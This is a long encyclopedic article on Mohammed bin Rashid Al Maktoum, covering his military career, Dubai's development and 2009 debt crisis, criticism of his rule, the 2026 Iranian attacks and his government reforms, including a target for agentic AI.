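# Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum: Public Career, Government Reforms and Books

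## Education, military training and the Ministry of Defence

Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum (born 15 July 1949) has been Ruler of Dubai and Vice President and Prime Minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) since 2006. He had by then been the federation's Minister of Defence for 34 years. Most accounts of that earlier career come from Sheikh Mohammed or from governments he leads. British files from the period, a Library of Congress study from the early 1990s and work by a few military historians provide outside accounts, which differ on several points.

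### Dubai and the federation

Dubai is one of the seven emirates, or hereditary monarchies, that make up the UAE. Until 1971 they were the Trucial States, Gulf sheikhdoms whose rulers governed at home while Britain handled defence and foreign relations. Sheikh Mohammed's father, Sheikh Rashid bin Saeed Al Maktoum, ruled Dubai from 1958, and its trade boomed under him. In 1968 Britain announced that it would leave, and in May 1970 the Foreign Secretary, Michael Stewart, told Parliament that British responsibilities would cease by the end of 1971 (Hansard, 1970). The withdrawal left the coast thinly defended. It had oil prospects and, according to the UAE's National Library and Archives, stronger neighbours with ambitions there.

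Abu Dhabi and Dubai agreed to form a union in February 1968. Six of the seven emirates agreed on a provisional constitution only on 18 July 1971, according to The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. The UAE was founded on 2 December 1971, and Ras Al Khaimah, the seventh emirate, joined in February 1972.

Under the constitution, the highest federal body is the Federal Supreme Council, made up of the emirates' rulers, who elect a President and a Vice President from among themselves for five-year terms. Each ruler has one vote, but substantive decisions need five votes, including those of both Abu Dhabi and Dubai, according to MEED's *UAE ministries*, a business publisher's guide. Either of these two emirates can therefore block a substantive decision. The President appoints the Prime Minister, who chairs the Cabinet, and the Cabinet works under the supervision of the President and the Supreme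 Council, as the UAE Government's *The UAE Cabinet* explains. Foreign policy, defence, security, immigration and communications are federal matters, and the emirates keep the remaining powers, according to Country Studies' *Persian Gulf States*, the Library of Congress study. Although defence was a federal matter, the provisional constitution also let each emirate keep its own armed forces, which shaped Sheikh Mohammed's job for the next quarter of a century.

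### School, Cambridge and Mons

Sheikh Mohammed was the third of Sheikh Rashid's four sons. According to the UAE Government's official biography, he had private tutors in Arabic and Islamic studies from the age of four and entered Al Ahmadiya School, a small primary school in the Deira district, in 1955. He then attended Al Shaab School and Dubai Secondary School, where he passed his exams in 1965. According to the same biography, Sheikh Rashid began preparing his sons for government in October 1958, within weeks of becoming ruler, and thought Mohammed best suited to security.

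Reynolds writes in *Sheikh Mohammed on embracing English manners and mashed potatoes*, drawing on Sheikh Mohammed's memoir *My Story*, that Sheikh Rashid resented relying on a translator in his long meetings with foreigners. In August 1966 he sent his son Mohammed, then 17, to the Bell School of Languages in Cambridge to learn English. Mohammed lodged with a landlady near the Botanic Garden on two pounds a week.

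He went from Cambridge to Mons Officer Cadet School in Aldershot, where the British Army trained British and foreign cadets as junior officers in short courses. The school closed in 1972, and Sandhurst took over its work. Sheikh Mohammed's course lasted six months, and The National's *Short film shows Sheikh Mohammed's time at UK cadet training school* (2024) dates it to 1968. A British government file from that year, the Arabian Gulf Digital Archive's *Military training for son of ruler of Dubai* (1968), contains progress reports and an invitation to Sheikh Rashid to attend the passing-out parade.

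His instructors at Mons made him senior under-officer, an appointment for the most senior cadets. According to Khaleej Times, Colonel David Brooks, who made the decision, recalled in a documentary that no overseas cadet had been an under-officer there before. The film marked the anniversary of a leadership centre named after Sheikh Mohammed, so it was not intended to be critical of him.

He also left with a sword of honour, awarded, according to his official biography, for the highest mark of any foreign or Commonwealth cadet in his intake. The award did not rank him against the British cadets. Brooks went further and called him the best officer cadet, but was recalling this more than half a century later.

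### The desert meeting and the posts of 1968

In 1968 Sheikh Rashid called his son home from Britain for a meeting with Sheikh Zayed bin Sultan Al Nahyan, the Ruler of Abu Dhabi, in a tent in the desert between their two emirates. There the two rulers agreed to unite. The signed text, Google Arts & Culture's *A Union Agreement between the Emirates of Abu Dhabi and Dubai* (1968), establishes the date as Sunday 18 February 1968 and the place as Sumaih. The same date appears in a second treaty between the two rulers, the United Nations' *Offshore boundary agreement between Abu Dhabi and Dubai* (1968), and in Sheikh Mohammed's own account, in the extracts from *My Story* in Al Shurafa's *The beginnings of the UAE, as told by Sheikh Mohammed Bin Rashid*. The official biography gives 18 October 1968, which appears to be a mistake, and other accounts give January.

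The agreement has only four articles. It created a union with one flag and joint responsibility for foreign affairs, education, health, nationality and immigration, but defence and internal security were to be shared only "in case of necessity". Sheikh Mohammed did not sign it, but his eldest brother, Sheikh Maktoum, signed as a witness for Dubai. Sheikh Mohammed remembers his father telling him, as they left the tent, that he would be responsible for protecting the union.

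According to Reynolds, Mohammed's time in Britain ended with that summons, but he may well have gone back. The British file also covers the Outward Bound sea school at Moray and proposals for more English teaching at Cambridge and at an army school in Beaconsfield, which is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's account.

His first public post, also in 1968, was head of Dubai Police and Public Security, which the British file confirms. Sheikh Rashid also put him in charge of defence, and the official biography gives his title as minister. He was 19 when Sheikh Rashid gave him the task of setting up a defence force for Dubai, according to The National's *Six stories we learned from Sheikh Mohammed's new book*. The Ministry of Defence in London thought him the most promising candidate for the task, according to Gulf Today's *British records pay glowing tributes to Sheikh Mohammed Bin Rashid's leadership*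 (2026).

Sheikh Mohammed held the title before the force existed. Lord and Yates date its formation to 1970 in *The Military and Police Forces of the Gulf States Volume 1*, but the description of a 1970–71 British file in the Arabian Gulf Digital Archive, *Trucial Oman Scouts; arrangements leading to formation of Union Defence Force*, still lists it as "proposed". In 1971 he also became chairman of a new Public Security Liaison Department. The appointment appears in the same archive's *Policy on Police and Special Branches in Persian Gulf* (1971), among the plans for policing the coast after the British left.

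### Federal minister at 22

On 9 December 1971, a week after the UAE was founded, Sheikh Maktoum formed the first federal Cabinet, with Sheikh Mohammed as Minister of Defence. Emirati accounts often call him the world's youngest defence minister, but they differ on when he became one. The official biography dates this to 1968, based on a title from his father in a sheikhdom that Britain was still bound to defend and that did not yet have an army. Ata, in *'Born leader' at 16*, a Gulf News article about British records, dates it to December 1971. The later date is sounder because by then there was a sovereign state with a Cabinet. Neither account compares his age with that of any other minister, so his being the youngest remains an official claim.

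The federal army under the Ministry of Defence was small. This Union Defence Force grew out of the Trucial Oman Scouts, a British-led force of about 1,600 men. According to Country Studies, only about 40 per cent of them were Arabs from the Trucial Coast. The same study puts Abu Dhabi's own defence force at 15,000 men and twelve Hawker Hunter fighter-bombers, Dubai's at 2,000 men and Ras Al Khaimah's at 900.

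*Trucial Oman Scouts*, a British file in the Arabian Gulf Digital Archive on handing over the Scouts, documents Sheikh Zayed's wish that no other force should rival Abu Dhabi's. Even within the new federation, each force kept to its own territory. A request in the same archive's *Abu Dhabi defence force* (1972) shows that an Abu Dhabi patrol needed permission from the Ruler of Ras Al Khaimah to cross his territory that year.

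### The Sharjah coup and the hijackings

Mohammed bin Rashid faced his first emergency as defence minister less than two months after taking office. On 24 January 1972, Sheikh Saqr bin Sultan Al Qasimi, who had ruled Sharjah until 1965, seized the palace of Sheikh Khalid bin Mohammed Al Qasimi, the cousin who had replaced him.

*October was long. Then another innocent soul was killed*, by Al Shurafa and Hotilin, excerpts the chapters of *My Story* in which Sheikh Mohammed describes these events. Sheikh Zayed, by then President, told him to finish the matter quickly. Sheikh Mohammed ordered the palace's electricity cut off, asked Abu Dhabi for troops and moved others from Dubai. He then went ahead of them with two men and spoke to Saqr by telephone as if he had an army with him. He told Saqr that he could fly out of the country if Khalid was well, but that otherwise Zayed would judge him.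 Saqr replied that Khalid was dead. Sheikh Mohammed gave him five minutes to come out, accepted his surrender and delivered him to Zayed, who put him under house arrest in Al Ain.

An encyclopaedia article, *1972 Sharjawi coup d'état attempt*, describes a siege instead, with a Union Defence Force of about 2,400 men facing 25. It lists Khalid, his son Ahmad and a bodyguard among the losses, and a British officer and several scouts as wounded. The two versions are compatible, since a telephone call can end a siege. But the wounded scouts mean that there was fighting, and Sheikh Mohammed hardly mentions the soldiers who did it. His version also shows that the minister acted on the President's order and had to ask Abu Dhabi for men.

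In 1973 hijackers from the Japanese Red Army and the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine diverted Japan Air Lines Flight 404, a Boeing 747 from Amsterdam, to Dubai. Sheikh Mohammed negotiated for days, and the hijackers let him on board, according to The National's *Ruler of Dubai reveals seven key moments from his life*. He did not secure the hostages' release, and the aircraft flew on to Libya, where the hijackers freed the hostages and blew up the plane. After talks later that year, three hijackers on KLM Flight 861 released their remaining hostages and gave up the plane in return for safe passage.

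He was back in the control tower in October 1977, when a hijacked Lufthansa Boeing 737 landed with 91 people on board. By his own account, he kept one of the hijackers talking for 48 hours and asked him several times to surrender. The plane refuelled and left after the hijackers threatened to kill a passenger every ten minutes. They murdered the captain, Jürgen Schumann, at the next stop, Aden.

In each hijacking, Sheikh Mohammed talked to the hijackers and waited rather than storm the aircraft. The outcome depended a good deal on who the hijackers were. Elsewhere a police negotiator might have had the job, but in Dubai it fell to Sheikh Mohammed, who was the defence minister, a former police chief and the Ruler's son.

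### One army, in stages

On 6 May 1976 the federation decided to merge the emirates' forces under a single command. Sheikh Mohammed described the process in a 2021 statement to the armed forces' journal (Dubai Media Office, *Armed Forces unification a historic achievement*). Sheikh Zayed set up a committee to study the merger, which sent its recommendations to the Supreme Council. The Supreme Council of Defence, chaired by Zayed and with the Minister of Defence as one of several members, then issued the decision. Sheikh Mohammed said the merger had to be gradual because the country was so short of qualified men.

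His speech for the fiftieth anniversary, published by the Dubai Media Office as *Under leadership of Mohamed bin Zayed, Armed Forces will remain impregnable fortress*, gives a slightly different account, in which the defence council first met after the resolution. Gulf News' *UAE Armed Forces through the years* attributes the decision to the Federal Supreme Council. Sheikh Zayed presided over both councils.

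In the 2021 statement, Sheikh Mohammed claimed only the honour of playing a part. In *My Story* he goes further, writing that on that day in 1976 he felt the mission was accomplished and the country had a real force. The Library of Congress study, written about seventeen years later, contradicts him, stating that true integration had not occurred. The separate forces carried on as before but were renamed regional commands, and Dubai's became the Central Military Command. Dubai's ruler saw the federal force as little more than an extension of Abu Dhabi's power.

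The quarrel became public in 1978, when Sheikh Zayed tried to make one of his sons, aged 18 according to the study, commander in chief. The appointment did not stand, but the episode made Dubai more determined to keep its command autonomous. In 1991 the US State Department estimated that the federal force had 60,000 men to defend six emirates and Dubai's had 12,000 to defend one. Dubai also bought its own tanks from Italy, while the rest of the army relied mainly on French armour. So for two decades after unification, the federal Minister of Defence came from the emirate that was resisting it. Official anniversaries omit this, and a 2021 Middle East Quarterly review of Athol Yates's history of the forces, *The Evolution of the Armed Forces of the United Arab Emirates*, describes the distrust among the emirates as one of the region's taboos.

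In December 1997, Sheikh Mohammed, by then Crown Prince of Dubai, decreed the merger of Dubai's military command with the UAE armed forces. MEES's *Dubai To Merge Its Forces With UAE Federal Army* (1997), a newsletter report from the following week, dates the decision to 7 December. The Gulf News timeline gives 2 December, the UAE's national day. The MEES report is better evidence because it was written at the time, but the dates could both be right if the order was issued on one day and announced on the other.

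### Lebanon and Kuwait

The armed forces undertook their first task abroad in 1976, the year they were unified, when the UAE sent troops to Lebanon with the Arab Deterrent Force, a joint Arab mission to stop the civil war there. According to his official biography, Sheikh Mohammed ordered the deployment. In his memoir, he describes preparing the men and memorising their faces and what he could learn about their families.

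Kuwait was a larger operation. The official biography places UAE forces at the forefront of the coalition that expelled Iraq in 1991, and Sheikh Mohammed wrote that they were among the first to enter the country. According to Country Studies, the UAE reportedly contributed several hundred soldiers to a joint Gulf force and carried out air strikes, and six Emiratis were killed in combat. The UAE's bases and money probably mattered more. American aircraft bombed Iraqi positions from the UAE, and American ships operated out of its ports. By mid-1991, Emirati support for other countries in the war had reportedly reached $6 billion, of which nearly $3.8 billion went to the United States. The State Department credited the UAE with being the first Gulf state to propose joint military action to deter Iraq.

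It is hard to tell how much of this was the minister's doing. The orders Sheikh Mohammed recalls from August 1990 concerned Dubai's economy. Officials were to let anyone leave and take their cash with them. He writes that the same people brought the money back within weeks.

### What the ministry controlled

Country Studies describes the chain of command in 1992. Sheikh Zayed was commander in chief, and his son Sheikh Khalifa, the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi, held immediate command as his deputy. A chief of staff based in Abu Dhabi ran operations. The Ministry of Defence, in Dubai, dealt mainly with administration, personnel and logistics and apparently had "little influence on operational aspects" of the force.

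Yates, in *Challenging the accepted understanding of the executive branch* (2020), argues that executive power over national security lies outside the Cabinet, with a group of agencies and posts defined in legislation, while the Cabinet handles all other policy. If Yates is right, becoming Prime Minister gave Sheikh Mohammed no command over the army.

The UAE's armed forces also have roots in Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Zayed founded the Abu Dhabi Defence Force in 1965, and within a decade it was flying supersonic jets, according to Khalifa University's summary of a lecture by Yates. In *The formation of military intelligence in the United Arab Emirates*, Yates treats the Abu Dhabi force as the direct predecessor of today's armed forces. He is not fully independent, since he teaches at Khalifa University, a state institution in Abu Dhabi, but the Library of Congress study suggests the same.

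Sheikh Mohammed's own speeches also credit other leaders with developing the armed forces. In 2021 he attributed the training of Emirati officers to the leadership of Sheikh Zayed, Sheikh Khalifa and President Mohamed bin Zayed, who was then deputy supreme commander. In 2026 he credited the President with guiding the development of every branch. This praise is consistent with the outside evidence, although a Vice President owes his President some courtesy on an anniversary.

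The date Sheikh Mohammed left the ministry is less clear than the date he joined it. One account ends his term in 2020. An undated message on the ministry's website from him as "Prime Minister and Minister of Defence" shows only that he held the post at some point under Sheikh Khalifa, who was President from 2004 to 2022. The 2021 statement lists his other titles but not this one. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends Zayed College graduation ceremony* reports that a Minister of State for Defence Affairs accompanied him at a military graduation in February 2023, but a minister of state can serve under a minister. None of this evidence establishes that he resigned or was dismissed.

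Sheikh Mohammed's son Sheikh Hamdan, the Crown Prince of Dubai, became Minister of Defence and a Deputy Prime Minister on 14 July 2024. President Mohamed bin Zayed approved the appointment and Sheikh Mohammed announced it, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed visits the UAE Ministry of Defence*. On his first visit to the ministry as minister, Sheikh Hamdan named his father and the President as its founders, although the President was ten years old when the UAE was formed in 1971.

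## From Crown Prince to Ruler of Dubai and Prime Minister

### The airport, oil and an airline

While he was Minister of Defence, Sheikh Mohammed also ran large parts of Dubai's economy, first for his father, Sheikh Rashid, and then for his eldest brother. According to the UAE Government's official biography, on 25 August 1977 Sheikh Rashid announced a committee, headed by Sheikh Mohammed, to manage Dubai Airport. Sheikh Mohammed also took charge of Dubai's oil, then its main source of income. In 1985 he took on the Jebel Ali Free Zone, an industrial area around Jebel Ali port. A free zone has its own business rules and usually lets foreigners own their companies outright.

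Mohammed adopted an open-skies policy at the airport, which let foreign airlines fly to Dubai freely. This led to a dispute with the regional carrier Gulf Air, and in March 1985 he asked Maurice Flanagan, the head of the Dubai travel company Dnata, to start a new airline. Flanagan said he needed $10 million. The new airline, Emirates, made its first flight on 25 October 1985.

Besides the $10 million, Dubai provided Emirates with $75 million in facilities and materials. Emirates has always maintained that it has received no subsidy since. That may be true in the narrow sense, but the same man oversaw the airline and its home airport, an advantage that subsidy figures would not include. Flanagan built the company, and Sheikh Mohammed's uncle, Sheikh Ahmed bin Saeed, chaired it. In May 2001 Sheikh Ahmed confirmed that Emirates planned to buy up to 60 wide-body aircraft, worth $10 billion, on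 Sheikh Mohammed's instructions.

### Crown Prince, 1995 to 2006

Sheikh Rashid died in October 1990 and Sheikh Maktoum succeeded him. On 3 January 1995 Sheikh Maktoum signed two decrees, one naming Sheikh Mohammed Crown Prince and the other naming their brother Sheikh Hamdan deputy ruler. Hamdan was older than Mohammed, so the succession did not simply follow birth order.

Many accounts say, with good reason, that Sheikh Mohammed was Dubai's de facto ruler for the next eleven years, while his brother held the title. He launched the Dubai Shopping Festival in 1995 and the Palm, a resort on man-made islands, in 2001. He also launched the Burj Al Arab hotel, which opened in 1999. Bedirian (2024), in *Timeframe*, credits him with leading the projects of those years that made Dubai a centre for trade and tourism. In 2002, while still Crown Prince, he decreed that foreigners could buy property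 in the emirate, a decision the ruler would normally make.

In *Dubai Ruler Becomes UAE Vice President, Prime Minister*, a news report from the week of Sheikh Maktoum's death, Hasan (2006) wrote that Sheikh Mohammed had "transformed Dubai into the Gulf's trade and tourism hub", although he had been Ruler for only two days. But Hasan also called Sheikh Maktoum "the founder of modern Dubai". Nearly all the evidence that Sheikh Mohammed was de facto ruler before his accession concerns the economy, and Sheikh Maktoum was also the federation's Prime Minister throughout that period.

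### How the development model worked

Dubai lacked a tax base, so the government could not pay for a much larger city out of revenue. But under Dubai's laws the ruling family owns all undeveloped land, which let the Ruler assign desert or shoreline to a project without buying it.

A state-linked company, which he could create by decree, then took on the project. The best known of these companies is Dubai World, launched in July 2006. The government of Dubai owns it, and its holdings included the ports operator DP World, the property developer Nakheel and an investment company, Istithmar World. Dubai Holding, by contrast, is Sheikh Mohammed's own corporate portfolio, although the government gives it land for free. If a project depended on attracting foreign firms, the government made the site a free zone.

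The companies borrowed to build. WBUR's *Dubai meltdown* (2009) attributes much of Dubai World's growth to cheap loans. From 2002 developers could also sell to foreigners, which gave them a far larger market than Dubai's own citizens. Sales brought in cash and raised the price of neighbouring land, and higher prices made the next loan easier to get. This worked as long as prices rose and banks kept lending.

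On 29 October 1999 Sheikh Mohammed announced Dubai Internet City, a free zone for technology companies, to be ready in 365 days. The first tenants arrived in October 2000. They got long leases, full ownership of their businesses and fast access to government services. About 15,000 people eventually worked there. Dubai Media City, a similar zone for broadcasters and publishers, followed in November 2000.

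The deadline was realistic because one government controlled the land, the rules and the licensing offices, so it did not have to bargain with landowners or persuade a legislature. Internet City was a fairly safe investment because its tenants paid rent every year. The Palm was riskier because Nakheel had to build the islands and find buyers for the homes on them.

### The succession of 2006

Sheikh Maktoum died in Australia on 4 January 2006, and Sheikh Mohammed became Ruler of Dubai the same day. The 1995 decree had already settled the succession within the family, and the other emirates had no vote on it.

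Only a ruler could become Vice President, so Sheikh Mohammed first had to succeed his brother as ruler of Dubai. The Federal Supreme Council elected him Vice President on 5 January.

Sources disagree about when he became Prime Minister. The President, then Sheikh Khalifa, proposes a Prime Minister and the Supreme Council approves the choice. The official biography dates both steps to 11 February. But Hasan, quoting the state news agency at the time, reported that the council had asked him to form a government on 5 January. A Gulf News timeline republished by Zawya (2007) gives the same date and adds that Sheikh Khalifa approved the new Cabinet on 9 February. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid and government members sworn in before President* (2006) records that the swearing-in took place on 11 February. A Prime Minister must take the oath before assuming office, so his term began that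 day, although the rulers had chosen him on 5 January.

The constitution, in the English text of the Constitute Project's *United Arab Emirates 1971 (rev. 2009)*, does not reserve any of these offices for a particular emirate. By custom, the Ruler of Abu Dhabi becomes President and the Ruler of Dubai becomes Vice President. The Prime Minister does not have to be a ruler. Sheikh Maktoum formed the first Cabinet in 1971, when his father still ruled Dubai. One man holds all three posts under an understanding between the two largest emirates. Each has a veto in the Supreme Council, so neither could easily end the arrangement alone.

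### A Prime Minister under a President from Abu Dhabi

Sheikh Mohammed can make law in Dubai by decree. When residents complained about high rents, he capped increases at 15 per cent and then, on 1 January 2007, at 7 per cent.

His federal powers are narrower. As Prime Minister, he follows up on the ministers' work and has the casting vote when the Cabinet ties. He proposes ministers, but the President appoints them. The Cabinet drafts federal laws and the budget. Bills then go to the Federal National Council, a forty-member assembly, for debate, and then to the President and the Supreme Council for approval. The President can dismiss the Prime Minister if the Supreme Council agrees, and this also removes the rest of the Cabinet.

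As Prime Minister, he is formally the President's subordinate. But he also sits on the Supreme Council as Ruler of Dubai, where he can use Dubai's veto to block any federal law. If the council treats the dismissal of a Prime Minister as a substantive matter, he can also block his own removal. Much of his influence in the federation comes from ruling Dubai, and he would keep that influence if he gave up the premiership.

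Money also limits what the Prime Minister can do. Each emirate owns its natural resources, so he cannot spend Abu Dhabi's oil revenue. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet, reviews national achievements*, an official review of his twenty years in office, puts the federal budget for 2026 at 90 billion dirhams, up from less than 27 billion in 2006. The 2026 budget equals only about 5 per cent of the country's 2024 GDP, which the review gives as 1.77 trillion dirhams. The review also states that the budget grew by 167 per cent, but its figures imply growth of more than 230 per cent.

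Mohammed bin Rashid's first Cabinet abolished four ministries and created new ones, according to Zawya. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid heads new Cabinet meeting* (2006) reports that at the Cabinet's first meeting, on 20 February 2006, he declared that ministries had full administrative and financial independence and announced a unit to measure their performance.

Sheikh Khalifa, the President, had a stroke in 2014 and rarely appeared in public afterwards. Under the constitution, the Vice President exercises the President's powers whenever the President is absent "for any reason". But Mohamed bin Zayed, the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi, was the country's de facto leader after the stroke, according to Fanack's *Politics of UAE*, an online guide to the country. Sheikh Mohammed, the Vice President, was acting President only from Sheikh Khalifa's death on 13 May 2022 until Mohamed bin Zayed's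 election as President the next day.

### The debt crisis of 2009

Dubai's property bubble burst in mid-2008, and the global financial crisis shut off international lending, as the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2010) noted in its annual review. This deprived Dubai's development model of the rising prices and new loans it needed.

On 25 November 2009, Dubai's department of finance announced that it had raised $5 billion from two Abu Dhabi banks. Two hours later it asked creditors of Dubai World and Nakheel to accept a pause in repayments until 30 May 2010. Kerr and Hughes (2009) reported in the Financial Times that officials had spent months assuring investors that Dubai, which had gross debt of $80 billion, would meet all its obligations. Nakheel was due to repay a bond of about $4 billion on 14 December.

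Published figures for Dubai World's debt vary because they measure different things. Its total liabilities were $59 billion, according to TradeArabia's *Dubai ‘may face shakeup after debt standstill’* (2009). On 30 November the company announced that it would restructure $26 billion of this, according to an IMF timeline of the crisis (2009). The final deal covered $23.5 billion or $24.9 billion, depending on the source.

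In December, Abu Dhabi put $10 billion into a fund for struggling Dubai companies, on top of $10 billion from the UAE's central bank, and Nakheel repaid its bond, according to The National's *Recovery timetable of Dubai World* (2010). The government of Dubai would cover Dubai World's running costs and interest only if the company's creditors agreed to the standstill, WBUR reported.

A majority of creditors accepted a settlement in 2010. Euromoney's *Restructuring* sets out the terms:

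- Lenders other than the government exchanged their claims for new debt of the same face value, with $4.4 billion due in five years and $10 billion in eight.
- The government of Dubai converted $8.9 billion that the company owed it into shares, which put its own claims behind everyone else's.
- It also injected $1.5 billion in new money. Abu Dhabi funded much of the government's contribution.

The deal was worth less to lenders than the 100 per cent recovery Euromoney cited when presenting it as an example for others to follow. The five-year debt paid only 1 per cent interest, so to a bank that could earn 5 per cent elsewhere, it was worth about 83 cents on the dollar. Still, lenders to a bankrupt property group often do much worse, and Dubai's defenders can fairly point out that it never defaulted on a bond.

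Critics were more interested in how Dubai had got into trouble than in the terms. The Gulf Research Center, a think tank, noted that government spending made up only 11 per cent of Dubai's GDP, so one could argue that "the state is its corporations" and shares their troubles. Lenders had assumed that the government would back the companies and that Abu Dhabi would back the government. MEED's *Debt storm threatens Dubai’s ambitions* predicted that Abu Dhabi would attach conditions to its help and described Dubai's ability to borrow as "decimated".

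The critics were right about the guarantee, because Dubai could not have repaid on its own. It also could not repay its rescuers, Abu Dhabi and the central bank, on time. In 2014 they rolled over the $20 billion for five more years at 1 per cent interest, or $200 million a year, according to Reuters' *UAE, Abu Dhabi roll over $20 billion of Dubai's debt* (2014). The gloomier forecasts did not come true. The UAE's economy shrank 3.2 per cent in 2009 and grew an estimated 3.2 per cent in 2010, according to the IMF's *United Arab Emirates-2011 Article IV Consultation Concluding Statement* (2011), although those figures include Abu Dhabi's oil.

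Sheikh Mohammed's official biography mentions the financial crisis only to say that he took journalists' questions about it online in April 2009, seven months before the standstill.

### Criticism of how he rules

Dubai has no elected government, and Sheikh Mohammed rules it as an absolute monarch. The only elections are federal, for the Federal National Council, where Dubai has eight of the forty seats. The first election took place in December 2006, his first year as Prime Minister, and only members of an electoral college could vote.

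According to the official account, Mohammed bin Rashid consults the public directly. His biography describes regular sessions, online and in person, and a 2013 appeal for ideas on health and education that led the Cabinet to set up a national institute for medical specialisations. These sessions may well improve policy, but they don't give the public the power to reject a policy or replace him. The preamble to the UAE constitution promises progress towards "a full-fledged representative democratic regime" but sets no date.

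Human rights organisations accuse the UAE authorities of torturing government critics and making others disappear. The constitution bans torture, but it guarantees free expression only "as provided in law", which lets the government set the limits. Sheikh Mohammed promised media freedom when he launched Internet City, and in 2007 he issued a decree against imprisoning journalists.

Critics also find it hard to tell the state's assets from the family's. According to the official biography, the ruling family "contributed" to free zones such as Media City. But when the government of Dubai gives land to Dubai Holding, the Ruler is in effect on both sides of the transaction. The constitution bars a serving Prime Minister from commercial activity and from business dealings with the government of any emirate. It is debatable whether owning a company that others manage breaks this rule.

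In *Re Al M*, a judgment published in October 2021, Sir Andrew McFarlane of the English High Court found that agents acting with Sheikh Mohammed's "express or implied authority" had hacked phones using Pegasus spyware. Sheikh Mohammed denied the allegations and said it was not appropriate for a head of government to give evidence on state security in a foreign court.

### Two families in one Cabinet

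In 2023 Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the President's brother, became a second Vice President. The constitution as revised in 2009 provides for only one, chosen from among the rulers, and Sheikh Mansour is not a ruler. His appointment also makes it less clear who would stand in for an absent President, a role that until then had been Sheikh Mohammed's alone.

Sheikh Mohammed's family has also gained federal posts. His son Sheikh Maktoum, the Minister of Finance, became a Deputy Prime Minister in 2021, and Sheikh Hamdan, the Minister of Defence, became one in 2024. The other three deputies, Sheikh Mansour, Interior Minister Sheikh Saif and Foreign Minister Sheikh Abdullah, are brothers of the President. When Sheikh Mohammed became Prime Minister in 2006, he had two deputies, both from Abu Dhabi's ruling family.

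### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 Iran began firing missiles and drones at the UAE in retaliation for American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Drones hit Dubai's airport several times, and debris from an interception started a fire at Jebel Ali port. By 10 May the attacks had killed 15 people.

President Mohamed bin Zayed led the military response. In early March he told the country that it was "in a period of war", according to The News' *UAE is 'no easy prey', says President Al Nahyan* (2026). *UAE President visits Ministry of Defence* (2026), on the UAE President's website, reports that he was briefed there as Supreme Commander on 8 March, with Sheikh Hamdan beside him as minister. Sheikh Mohammed met the President in Dubai the next day, and they discussed the work of military and civil institutions. Sheikh Hamdan was the one who reassured Dubai's business leaders, promising them continuity,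 according to The National's *We will emerge stronger* (2026).

Sheikh Mohammed's main role was to keep the civil government working and to be seen doing so. On 29 March he chaired a Cabinet meeting with a routine agenda. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, ministers approved a space strategy, a nutrition strategy and more than 120 international agreements. They also renewed the membership of the bodies responsible for food security and civil aviation security, which mattered more under bombardment. He praised the armed forces and promised that the country would "return stronger", but credited the President with the leadership.

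The German broadcaster DW described a trend among Dubai influencers, who posted videos asking whether they were scared and answering, "No, because I know who protects us", over pictures of Sheikh Mohammed and Sheikh Hamdan. Criticism carries risks in Dubai, so such posts are poor evidence of what residents thought.

On 9 April, after the United States and Iran announced a two-week ceasefire, Sheikh Mohammed asked everyone in the country to fly the national flag. The UAE had by then intercepted 537 ballistic missiles, 26 cruise missiles and 2,256 drones, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid calls for UAE flag above every home* (2026). Two days later, he and the President declared in a joint statement that the UAE had overcome the crisis (UAE President's website, *UAE President and Mohammed bin Rashid*, 2026). The declaration was premature, as air defences had intercepted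 14 more ballistic missiles by 10 May, and on 1 November the President's diplomatic adviser, Anwar Gargash, was still warning that the country was "braced for worst", according to Ghanem's *UAE does not want new round of conflict* (2026).

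## How the government reforms work

Sheikh Mohammed has reformed government in much the same way since he was Crown Prince of Dubai. He announces a target in public, usually with a deadline and often with a promise to be first in the world. Each government body must then meet numerical targets, called performance indicators, and he judges its head by the results. A named official runs the programme, the Cabinet reviews it, and people who do well can expect awards or promotion. His plan of April 2026, to hand half of the federal government's work to AI agents within two years, follows the same pattern, although none of the main announcements defines what counts towards the half.

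### From online government to a minister for AI

On 11 May 1999, Sheikh Mohammed announced that Dubai's whole government would be online within 18 months, which would have made it the first fully online government in the world, according to the UAE Government's official biography. Unlike Dubai Internet City, the online government may have missed its deadline. The 18 months ended in November 2000, but in Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026), Mohammad Al Gergawi, now Minister of Cabinet Affairs, dates the e-government initiative to 2001. The biography also mentions an e-government initiative in 1995.

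As Prime Minister he brought the method to the federal ministries, starting with the performance unit of 2006. On 17 April 2007 he presented the first federal government strategy, meant to make better use of federal money and make federal bodies more accountable. The first Cabinet retreat, a special meeting where ministers discuss national priorities, took place the same year. At a retreat in December 2013 ministers tried out a "Government Creativity Lab" for developing services, and Sheikh Mohammed then told every federal body to adopt it.

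A government excellence award in Mohammed bin Rashid's name dates from 2009, and a programme to raise standards of service dates from 2011. The biography lists both but does not mention any minister or director who lost a post over a missed target.

In UAE Vision 2021, Mohammed bin Rashid set the goal of making the UAE one of the best countries in the world by the federation's fiftieth anniversary. That goal can't be measured directly, so a seven-year National Agenda set indicators for education, health care, the economy, policing, housing, infrastructure and government services. The biography, dated December 2024, three years after the deadline, describes these aims but does not report how many of the indicators the country met.

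In May 2013 Sheikh Mohammed launched mobile government, to offer public services round the clock. In 2017 the UAE appointed a Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, the first in the world by the official account, and adopted an AI strategy that runs to 2031. Omar Al Olama now holds the post, which also covers the digital economy and remote work. The government first set a numerical target for how much AI to use in 2026.

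### The 50 per cent target

At a Cabinet meeting in April 2026, Sheikh Mohammed announced that 50 per cent of federal sectors, services and operations would run on agentic AI within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Agentic AI systems carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little or no human action in between. To renew a licence, for example, an agent would find the documents, fill in the form and file it, rather than explain the process as an ordinary chatbot can.

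He said that over those two years the government would judge ministers, directors general and whole organisations on their ability to adopt the change, speed in applying the new standards and mastery of AI tools, but he did not list accuracy or fairness as criteria.

Agents need access to records, which are spread across many government bodies. At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a policy that makes digital records the official source of core data. Another policy lets federal bodies, the emirates and private companies share data, so the government needs to collect each item only once.

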